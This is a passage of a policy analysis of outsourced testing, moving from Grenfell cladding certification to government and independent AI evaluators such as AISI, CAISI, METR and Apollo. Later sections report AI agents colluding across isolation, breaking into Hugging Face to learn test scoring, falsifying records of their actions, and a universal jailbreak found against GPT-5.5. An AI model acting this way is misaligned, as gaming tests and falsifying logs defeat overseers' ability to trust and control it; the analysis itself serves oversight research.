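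The contractor keeps all the money it saves and ignores the harm, b(e), because the harm does not reduce its payoff. To be paid for an improvement, it must negotiate a higher price, and the model assumes that it gets half the value. A public manager needs approval for both cost cuts and improvements, so the government can refuse harmful cuts. But the government could also take the manager's idea and replace them, so the manager can bargain only over the fraction λ of the gain that would be lost without them. Public managers therefore have less reason than contractors to look for savings or improvements.

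Suppose that effort costing e thousand pounds saves 20√e thousand pounds, that improvements follow the same formula, and that λ is one half. The results, in thousands of pounds, depend on how much harm each pound saved causes.

| Harm per £1 saved | Contractor's savings | Public manager's savings | Net benefit, contractor | Net benefit, public manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20p | 200 | 40 | 135 | 72 |
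| 50p | 200 | 25 | 75 | 55 |
| 80p | 200 | 10 | 15 | 46 |

The contractor makes the same cuts however much harm they do. In this example, public provision becomes better once each pound saved does about 63p of harm. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny conclude that the case for public provision is strongest where hidden cuts can do great damage and innovation matters little. Private provision does better where a contract or competition can prevent the damage, or where innovation is valuable. They thought rubbish collection suited contractors but prisons often did not, partly because a contract cannot easily control how guards use force.

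The model fits BRE's work for the government fairly well. A ministry can order a report on a fire but can hardly specify how hard the investigator should think about it. The Inquiry found BRE's fire investigations superficial at best and judged that a 2015 research project had no scientific value. The Construction Index's account of these findings also says that limited money and time, and restrictive contracts, held the investigations back, so the government was responsible for some of the economising.

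The model fits the tests for manufacturers less well. Its buyer wants good quality but cannot see all of it, whereas Celotex wanted a pass. As in Gujarat, the problem was that the company being checked paid the checker. Much of the missing work was also easy to specify. BRE's written procedures already required staff to compare the rig with the drawings, and no one has shown that they skipped this to save money. Better enforcement of the existing rules might have caught the extra boards without any change of ownership.

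### Deceit, neglect and the years before 1997

A rival explanation, supported by a great deal of evidence, is that manufacturers deceived everyone. In 2006 an Arconic sales representative told senior colleagues that the company had given customers certificates that did not apply to the products it was selling. From at least 2009 Celotex measured its boards' insulating performance several times a day, reported the best figure and hid the practice from the BBA. It also hid the failed test and the extra boards from NHBC, and let LABC go on misunderstanding the fire rules because the mistake helped Celotex.

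Deceit explains why certifiers who never saw the rig believed the report, but not why BRE wrote the report it did if Clark knew what was on the rig, or why NHBC approved K15 after its specialists knew that the evidence was missing. Manufacturers' dishonesty is one of the main reasons for having independent tests, so a testing system that works only with honest clients fails at part of its job.

Officials' neglect is a stronger rival explanation. In 1999 a parliamentary committee told the government not to wait for a fatal fire before dealing with dangerous cladding. In 2001 a BRE test for the ministry gave striking results for panels with the same type of core as Grenfell's. The ministry didn't publish the results or warn the industry, and it kept an inadequate small-scale standard in its guidance until after 2017. Local Government Lawyer's *Final report into Grenfell disaster gives damning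 verdict* quotes Michael Gove, the minister responsible in 2023, who called the system of regulation "faulty" and said unscrupulous people had exploited it. With clearer rules, a flattering test report would have been much less useful to Celotex.

Privatisation may have contributed to this neglect. The ministry no longer had its own scientific advice on fire safety and depended on what BRE chose to tell it. After 1997 it also limited the scope of the advice it sought. This supports the prediction that a body loses expertise when it contracts work out. But BRE did not describe the danger clearly in its report on the 2001 test, and the ministry received many other warnings that it could have understood without laboratory expertise.

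Some of BRE's failures began while it was still a government body, before its privatisation in 1997. In 1991, fire spread up the cladding of Knowsley Heights, a tower block near Liverpool. BRE recognised then that small-scale tests could not show how cladding would behave, yet the Inquiry found nothing to suggest that it told the ministry. Its report on that fire missed important causes, as did its reports on later fires. No one can compare its BS 8414 tests before and after privatisation, because the test did not yet exist in 1997.

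Commercial pressure clearly weakened inspection at NHBC and influenced LABC, and it probably made BRE too accommodating. But the rules were already unclear and several manufacturers were willing to cheat, so the case does not show that privatisation caused the fire.

### Reform since the fire

In December 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outside walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres high in England, which closed the route that Celotex had used. Since October 2023 developers of high-rise homes in England have been unable to choose their inspector. A public body, the Building Safety Regulator, now approves the work, and it has no reason to fear losing a customer to a more lenient rival. However, the regulator is now judged on how quickly it handles applications. In 2025 it took far longer than its 12-week target to approve many schemes, and ministers pressed it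 to speed up.

Testing and certification have changed less. UKAS has changed its contracts so that confidentiality no longer prevents it from disclosing fraud or danger. The Inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would be responsible for testing and certifying products. johansen.se's *Grenfell inquiry* notes that it did not call for BRE's return to public ownership, which the mayor of London and the firefighters' union wanted.

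In February 2025 the government accepted 49 of the Inquiry's 58 recommendations in full and the other nine in principle. It agreed to create the single regulator but refused to let it test or certify products, arguing that this would create a new conflict of interest. The argument has some merit, because a regulator that had certified a dangerous panel might be slow to admit it. A public laboratory that depended on manufacturers' fees could also come to resemble LABC. But the decision leaves testing and certification to commercial organisations, so the reliability of their work depends heavily on how closely the regulator supervises them.

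The government published a plan for the regulator in December 2025. In January 2026 it moved the Building Safety Regulator into a new public body as a first step, while consulting on the rest. None of these changes stops manufacturers from choosing and paying the laboratories that test their products.

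## Government AI testing institutes in Britain and the United States

In November 2023 the British and American governments each announced an institute to test the most capable AI models. Taxpayers fund both, so neither has to win customers, as BRE did after 1997, or rely on fees from the companies it checks, as Gujarat's auditors did. Commercial measures could still affect them, because the ministers and officials who set their budgets may judge them by numbers, and the developers who give them access to models may withdraw it if they dislike the results.

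### What Britain counts

In 2025–26 the AI Security Institute (AISI) was part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It cannot approve or block a model. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said in the written parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence* that its role is to build an evidence base on AI's risks, inform government decisions and help make AI more secure.

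In its annual report for that year, DSIT (2026) credited AISI with testing more than 30 of the most advanced models and growing to over 100 technical staff. It also listed AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* and its access agreements with the major developers. DSIT's research budget for the four years from 2026–27 includes £240 million for the institute, an average of £60 million a year.

DSIT groups its work under four outcomes, and AISI comes under "technology you can trust". The only key indicator for that outcome is the share of adults who say they encountered potentially harmful content or behaviour online in the previous four weeks. It was 63 per cent in spring 2022 and 66 per cent in mid-2025. The indicator does not measure the quality of AISI's tests. AISI could double its output or close down without visibly changing the figure, so the indicator gives its staff no reason to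 change how they test.

The number of models tested is a riskier measure because AISI can raise it. DSIT presents the number as an achievement and has not published a target for it. A target may still exist, because the department never published its internal delivery plan for 2025–26.

The number of models tested gives little sign of pressure to test faster. Officials said AISI had tested 16 models in its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. About 17 months later, in April 2026, ministers put the total at over 30. If the true figure was close to 30, the monthly rate fell by more than a third while the institute's staff grew. However, "over 30" is only a minimum, and later tests may have been much larger.

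Nobody can settle that from the published figures, because DSIT does not say what counts as a test. An afternoon of standard questions and two months of attacks on a model's safeguards could each count as one test. If the total became a target, AISI could raise it easily by testing more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. A Treasury official who divided the budget by the number of models would get several million pounds per model, and might conclude that the institute should do shorter tests and less research.

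A better record would show how many days the testers had with each model, whether they had the version that the developer released, and whether anyone checked the fixes. Ministers moved slightly towards this in a March 2026 answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reported that AISI's testing had found many vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic addressed before release. The public should care about that outcome, but the answer doesn't include how many vulnerabilities the companies did not address.

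### A start-up inside government

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers set up in 2023 under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. In its first progress report, that September, the taskforce described itself as a start-up inside government. Later reports resembled a start-up's updates to its investors. In February 2024 AISI announced that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and taken on 23 researchers since October. In May it listed a new office in San Francisco, the release of its testing software, a technical team of more than 30 and the appointment of a chief technology officer. DSIT reported similar measures in 2026, with figures for staff and models tested.

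The language borrows one of Hood's doctrines, private-sector management style, without the rest of New Public Management. AISI's staff do not compete with another public laboratory for contracts, and there is no sign that their pay depends on output. The style may well have helped. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (November 2026), Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government despite paying less than private companies. The drawback is that rapid growth, which start-ups report because their investors want it, does not show whether a testing body is missing things.

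AISI's dependence on developers is more worrying than the count. In February 2025, when ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a statement to the UK Parliament described its work as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier companies. DSIT lists access agreements among the year's successes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models, and that its reliance on their goodwill is under threat. If a company withdrew that goodwill, AISI would lose both its tests of the company's models and one of its reported achievements. This comes close to judging an evaluator by client satisfaction, even though the companies don't pay the institute.

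So far AISI's public record shows little leniency. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. But outsiders can judge only the findings that AISI publishes, and they couldn't tell a softened report from an accurate one.

### From safety institute to industry's point of contact

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. According to FedScoop, the centre's main role looked more or less the same as before.

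The centre's name changed again after President Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* explains. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing. Its staff sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons. They must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, beginning with the spread and adoption of AI throughout the American economy.

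An office that helps an industry win customers has a reason to avoid finding fault with the industry's products. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. CAISI does not regulate anyone, so its conflict is milder, but satisfying clients is much closer to CAISI's official purpose than to AISI's.

CAISI's publications are consistent with this having affected its work. In 2026 NIST listed assessments of three Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and CAISI assessed a fourth, Kimi K3, jointly with AISI. The two institutes published their joint reports on American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, in late 2024. When CAISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, its findings appeared as a few sentences in OpenAI's own report.

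The explanation may be innocent. The Chinese developers had released their models' weights, so CAISI needed no agreement to test them and had no commercial secrets to protect. It gets access to American models before release, under agreements, and some of what it learns may be too sensitive to publish. But CAISI may also have been following an order. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent the White House a letter about reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The assessment of GLM-5.3, a model released that August, shows that any such order was either temporary or allowed CAISI to publish on Chinese models. Political direction would explain this pattern of publication better than a commercial measure would.

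IFP, a think tank, put CAISI's operating budget at only $15 million. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for 60 people and leave nothing for computing. FedScoop reported that Representative Jay Obernolte proposed raising the budget to $100 million in 2026 but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need.

CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the Commerce Department reportedly chose a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher as director, changed its mind while he was joining, and then picked Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's science office. Meanwhile, the centre took on more work under new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's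 *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). NIST's description of the centre sets no target for how many tests it should complete.

### Thirty days' notice and a forced withdrawal

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

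The 30 days differ from an FDA review deadline because the developer chooses both the day it hands over the model and the day it releases it. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that gave the testers a week would still be within the terms. If handovers bunched at some point in the window, that would reflect developers' plans more than evaluators' habits. It would be useful to know how many working days testers actually get, but The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

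It soon became doubtful that the arrangement was voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. It allowed them back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

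CAISI seems to have had little to do with these decisions, although it is part of the department that made the first one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the withdrawal to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including the White House chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and several business leaders. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities, and CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline.

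This is an unusual form of decoupling, because officials took drastic action that seems to have depended little on the evaluators' work. No measure of CAISI's throughput or cost would explain that. It also means that legal power alone does not make evaluation matter, since the United States had the power to withdraw a model and used it with little involvement from its testers.

Britain had the opposite problem with the same models, because AISI could test them but could not make Anthropic delay their release. In a House of Lords exchange in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic went ahead with the release anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both before launch. The exchange doesn't establish what Anthropic fixed between the testing and the launch.

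### Six hours on GPT-5.5

The fullest public account of a government test that ended badly is about GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Before the launch, AISI received one version representative of the planned release and another that refused fewer dangerous requests. Testers can use the second kind to measure what a model can do if its safeguards fail.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, gives AISI's results. Allowed five attempts at each of the institute's expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5 per cent, compared with 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.4, although the margins of error were wide. In one of ten attempts, it also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders. AISI judged that GPT-5.5 may be able to attack at least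 small, poorly protected company networks without human help, once it has access to them.

Because the model had these abilities, OpenAI relied on safeguards to stop ordinary users from misusing it. AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards for a whole class of requests. It worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied and took six hours of expert work to develop.

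OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. It sent AISI a version to check, but a configuration problem in that version prevented the institute from verifying the final set-up. The matter was still unresolved when OpenAI published its report on 23 April.

OpenAI had also run separate campaigns with outside experts, and reported that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from them. This is some evidence for the safeguards, but it shows only that they stopped attacks OpenAI already knew about. AISI's result raised the question of whether skilled people starting afresh could find another jailbreak in an afternoon.

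A proper re-test could have been short. Suppose the changes had made no difference and experts find working methods at a steady average rate of one every six hours. Their chance of finding nothing in h hours is then e^(−h/6), which is 37 per cent after six hours and under 4 per cent after 20. Two or three working days without a success would therefore have been good evidence that the changes had helped. The six-hour figure comes from one success, so the true average could be quite different, but OpenAI and the public would still have known far more after a few days of testing than they did on release day.

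Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. It conceded that the new safeguards might be sound, and that OpenAI could still catch misuse by monitoring requests and banning accounts.

### Targets, timetables and missing powers

By OpenAI's own account, the check failed because of the version the company had supplied. A target for the number of models tested could also produce a gap like this, because re-testing a model already on the list adds nothing to the total. But AISI did more than such a target would have required. It could have added GPT-5.5 to the list after running only its standard cyber tasks, without testing the safeguards.

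OpenAI's timetable explains more. The company could have corrected the configuration and waited for AISI to finish, but it went ahead with the launch. Competition may be the reason, since DeepSeek released a new model the same week and Anthropic had recently shown a powerful one to selected organisations. But one launch cannot establish that. A series of releases would be needed to show whether developers allow less time for testing when a rival is close.

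The timetable mattered only because nobody could make OpenAI change it. If GPT-5.5 had been a drug, OpenAI's mistake would have kept it off the market until the reviewers had a working version. It therefore seems most likely that GPT-5.5 was released with the check unfinished because nobody had the legal power to delay it, and that such power was needed because OpenAI was in a hurry. The case can be explained without assuming that AISI's work was judged by a commercial measure.

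The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published in November, lists ten gaps in British law and treats the lack of a right to access models separately from the lack of a power to restrict or halt their release. A right of access would not have been enough here, because OpenAI had already given AISI access. AISI needed either the power to delay the launch or a regulator with that power that was willing to use it on AISI's advice. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on data and AI, recommended such a regulator in July, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

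British ministers have not settled on a policy. The government earlier promised a parliamentary committee that it would put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In October 2026 ministers proposed a clause for a cyber security bill that, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), his reason was that Britain might lose access to technology developed overseas if it regulated alone.

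That objection has some merit. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and a company that disliked a British rule could launch elsewhere first. Voluntary access can also go further than a law might require. OpenAI says that for an earlier round of tests on biological risks, it gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and internal policy guidance, and let it have particular protections switched off. Lawyers negotiating over a legal minimum might have conceded less. But a power to delay a release could exist alongside this cooperation, and the GPT-5.5 case shows that even generous access can fail at the last step.

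### Work that adds nothing to the count

AISI runs many long studies that add nothing to the number of models it has tested. Its staff would have little reason to run them if that number governed their work. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a study by AISI and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Such research requires recruiting people, designing experiments and waiting for results. AISI had already published another large persuasion study in the journal Science in December 2025.

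AISI posted about 40 items on its blog between January and late October 2026, and only four were mainly evaluations of a single named model. The rest covered work such as software for other testers, a study of 177,000 tools that AI agents use, and grants for 60 outside projects on AI alignment. The blog is an imperfect guide to how staff spend their time, since companies may want tests of unreleased models kept confidential. DSIT also reports AISI's publications as achievements, so staff may have as strong an incentive to publish research as a target would give them to run tests. Still, AISI doesn't seem to have sacrificed work that isn't counted.

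Pressure to look cheap or efficient could lead an institute to understate how dangerous a model is. AISI has found that models score higher on cyber tasks when evaluators let them use more computing power, and GPT-5.5's performance was still rising at the highest limits AISI set. A lower limit would have made the model look less dangerous, and readers of the result would not have known why. AISI has publicly warned against setting these limits too low.

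AISI has also disclosed a failure in its own testing. Over four days in July 2026, AI agents it was evaluating took 19 unsanctioned actions, some of which reached real systems, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. AISI identified no resulting harm and later published an investigation of one model's behaviour. Bevan and Hood would have called this the behaviour of a "saint". Such disclosure is easier when no manager's job depends on a clean record, so a stricter performance regime could discourage it.

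### Evaluation by contract in Brussels

The European Union has the legal powers that Britain lacks. Since August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act through its AI Office, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The Act also allows it to appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf.

The AI Office already buys some of its expertise from outside. In 2025 it invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, worth about €9 million in total, with separate contracts for subjects such as chemical and biological risks, cyber attacks and loss of control over AI. This arrangement is closer to New Public Management than either national institute is, because outside bodies compete for fixed-term contracts. Because the Commission pays the contractors, the developers they evaluate are not their clients. The danger,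 as Hart, Shleifer and Vishny described, is that a contractor will save money by cutting quality in ways the buyer cannot see.

The size of that danger depends partly on the award criteria. EU procurement rules allow the Commission to award contracts on the lowest price, the lowest cost or the best combination of price and quality. A common formula for the last option gives the cheapest bid 100 points for price and other bids proportionately fewer, then combines the price score with a quality score. The table shows how two imaginary bidders would fare under this formula.

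| Bidder | Quality score | Price | Total if price counts for 30% | Total if price counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | €2.0 million | 84 | 80 |
| B | 75 | €1.4 million | 82.5 | 87.5 |

The cheaper bidder wins once price counts for more than a third of the total score. The quality score also comes from a written proposal, before anyone has tested a model, so a bidder can earn it by promising careful work, and doing less later won't affect the award. The AI Office would need staff who can repeat some of the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and they will be harder to keep if contractors do all the interesting work.

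## Independent evaluators that depend on AI companies for access

Britain's AISI can see unreleased models only while developers cooperate, but it would still have a budget and a place in government if they stopped. Private evaluators have less security. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of advanced AI. Apollo Research looks for signs that models are working against their developers, and Transluce, also a nonprofit, studies how models behave and builds tools for doing so. None of the three has a legal right to see a model before release. If a commercial measure distorts their work, it is most likely to be client satisfaction, because a developer that dislikes a report can choose not to invite the evaluators back.

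### What the evaluators accept

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models. Payment never depends on what they find, and some assessors decline it.

METR's standard policy for independent assessments is to accept credits but not money, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its home page lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access and tokens, the units of text by which developers measure model use. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a company stopped giving tokens, donors could presumably replace them, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model.

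Transluce has made a similar choice. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither Transluce nor its staff are taking payment for the work it is about to begin at OpenAI, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and desks.

Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Apollo advertises a monitoring product, Watcher. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models, among the company's evaluators. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse OpenAI's models mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work, and relayed a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Work like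 this may well make models safer, but it is closer to consultancy than to an independent check.

The auditee-pays model does not describe how METR and Transluce are funded. METR does not seem to be driven much by throughput either. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies rather than single models, and METR designed the exercise to recur at intervals instead of at each launch. A body that wanted to test as many models as possible would probably not have chosen that format.

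### How access can act as payment

An evaluator that has had inside access to a frontier developer can answer questions that nobody else can. This makes its reports more interesting and probably helps it attract donors and staff. A developer can therefore reward an evaluator with access rather than money, and can punish it by withholding future access without breaking any agreement.

A small difference in the chance of an invitation can matter a great deal. Suppose a developer invites an evaluator back with probability r after each job, and that once it stops it never resumes. The evaluator can then expect

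r / (1 − r)

further jobs. If r is 0.9, that is nine jobs. If the evaluator always writes harsh reports, and this lowers r to 0.8, it is four. The developer would still be inviting its critic back four times out of five, and outsiders would find it hard to show that it was punishing anyone. A single harsh report costs much less. If the developer holds it against the evaluator only once, the expected number of jobs falls from nine to eight. On these assumptions, an evaluator can afford an occasional harsh report but not a reputation for them.

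Developers have reasons to tolerate criticism, though. A favourable report from a body known for flattery is worth little, and journalists would notice if METR lost its access to a developer just after criticising it. Anthropic also notes that it has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators or auditors. But a company can keep that pledge while replacing the evaluator it likes least.

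Developers have also controlled what evaluators may publish. In 2025 OpenAI released excerpts from its contracts for pre-deployment evaluation, which call the tester the "Supplier". The tester could publish research only after OpenAI had approved it in writing. OpenAI said the purpose of this review was to check for secrets and factual errors. The outputs of unreleased models, any work the tester produced using them, and the terms of the contract were all confidential.

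The resulting cuts could be modest. Sato, a member of METR's staff, wrote that METR's public report on GPT-5 had been cut to remove details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions. An approval clause can still influence a report when the company cuts nothing, because the evaluator drafts it knowing that the company will read it first.

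Developers also control how long outside testers have with a model before its release, which has typically been between a few days and a few weeks. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said that METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs had received both early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch. But METR reported that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time, with only simple supporting software, and that the model would probably have performed better if more effort had gone into the testing.

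Short tests and low limits on computing power make a model look safer, even if the tester has no wish to please anyone. Timing also affects which dangers a tester can find. Until recently, outside tests often covered only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argued that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is training the model or using it internally. A mild report on a finished model may therefore reflect the terms of the test rather than the evaluator's bias towards the company.

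### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate at its offices. METR published their report on 26 August.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack fell outside their task, but took part anyway. At least a fifth showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsifications.

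OpenAI and METR had agreed beforehand on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. METR found that it had. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to complete as intended, and an agent that cannot complete a task as intended has a strong reason to look for ways to cheat. The finding is useful, and also convenient for OpenAI, because it moves some of the blame from the model to the test.

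The agreement left out much of what the public might want to know about OpenAI, so the report covers the agents in much more detail than the company running them. METR did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone, whether the planned repairs were adequate, how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The period under investigation ended on 13 July, although agents compromised OpenAI's own systems after that date.

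The visit was meant to last two days. METR's early drafts pointed out gaps in the data it had seen, and OpenAI responded by inviting the team back twice and enlarging the set of transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300. This counts against a simple version of the idea that critics lose access.

Six days was still very little time for the amount of material. Many transcripts were several million tokens long. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people reading ten hours a day for six days would have finished fewer than four transcripts of one million tokens each.

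METR therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using OpenAI credits worth about $400,000, or some $67,000 a day. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They made errors that METR took some time to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. METR could not rule out that the reading agents had lied. Even with more money, METR would still have depended on OpenAI, which controlled how fast METR could use the model and raised the limit tenfold between the first visit and the last.

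In an unusually frank footnote, METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it had been aware its report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. These considerations affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but METR said it stood by its substantive claims.

That is the best direct evidence that access influences evaluators, and it comes from an evaluator with reason to deny it. METR's motive was partly public-spirited, because it wanted other developers to keep allowing inquiries. But readers get the same softened sentence whether an evaluator was protecting its own access or everyone's. METR did not list the judgement calls, so outsiders cannot tell whether they concerned a few adjectives or something larger.

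### Embedded evaluation

Apollo argued in September that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. The proposed remedy was embedded evaluation. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares three of these arrangements. Its sources are announcements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Transluce, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

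| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Like an employee's, with internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; limited contact with staff | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
| Company's control over publication | No veto, but it can require some redactions | It can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | It can ask for redactions, and bars results on internal-only models |
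| What the evaluator may disclose | Whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions and refusals limited its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and the effect on its conclusions |

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stressed that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

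OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised access like an employee's in September, but OpenAI's version fell short of that. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. These rules could easily deter employees who have concerns about OpenAI, and they are among the people an evaluator most needs to hear from.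 OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter more. About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. If METR had worked under Transluce's terms in the summer, it could have published very little of what it found. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will at least see them.

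Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. Security researchers commonly delay publication because a published weakness is dangerous until someone fixes it. The same delay could keep bad news from coming out until after a product launch, so a fixed limit on it would be valuable.

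Access is most likely to act as a reward when an evaluator's work is up for renewal. Transluce's pilot with OpenAI should end in mid-January, and the two organizations intend to follow it early in 2027 with a fuller assessment and deeper access, though they have not yet settled the terms. Transluce may therefore be finishing its report while OpenAI decides how much to show it next time. Transluce has some protection, because it can appeal to OpenAI's executives or to the board committee and can tell the public what OpenAI refused. These rights make a refusal more embarrassing for OpenAI, but they do not entitle Transluce to another assessment.

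Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners work for a public authority, and the bank cannot remove them. Nuclear inspectors, another common comparison, also work for a public authority. Companies' fees pay for much of their work, as at the FDA, but the companies cannot choose or remove them. No law yet protects METR's team from removal by Anthropic.

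### Have the evaluators gone easy on their hosts?

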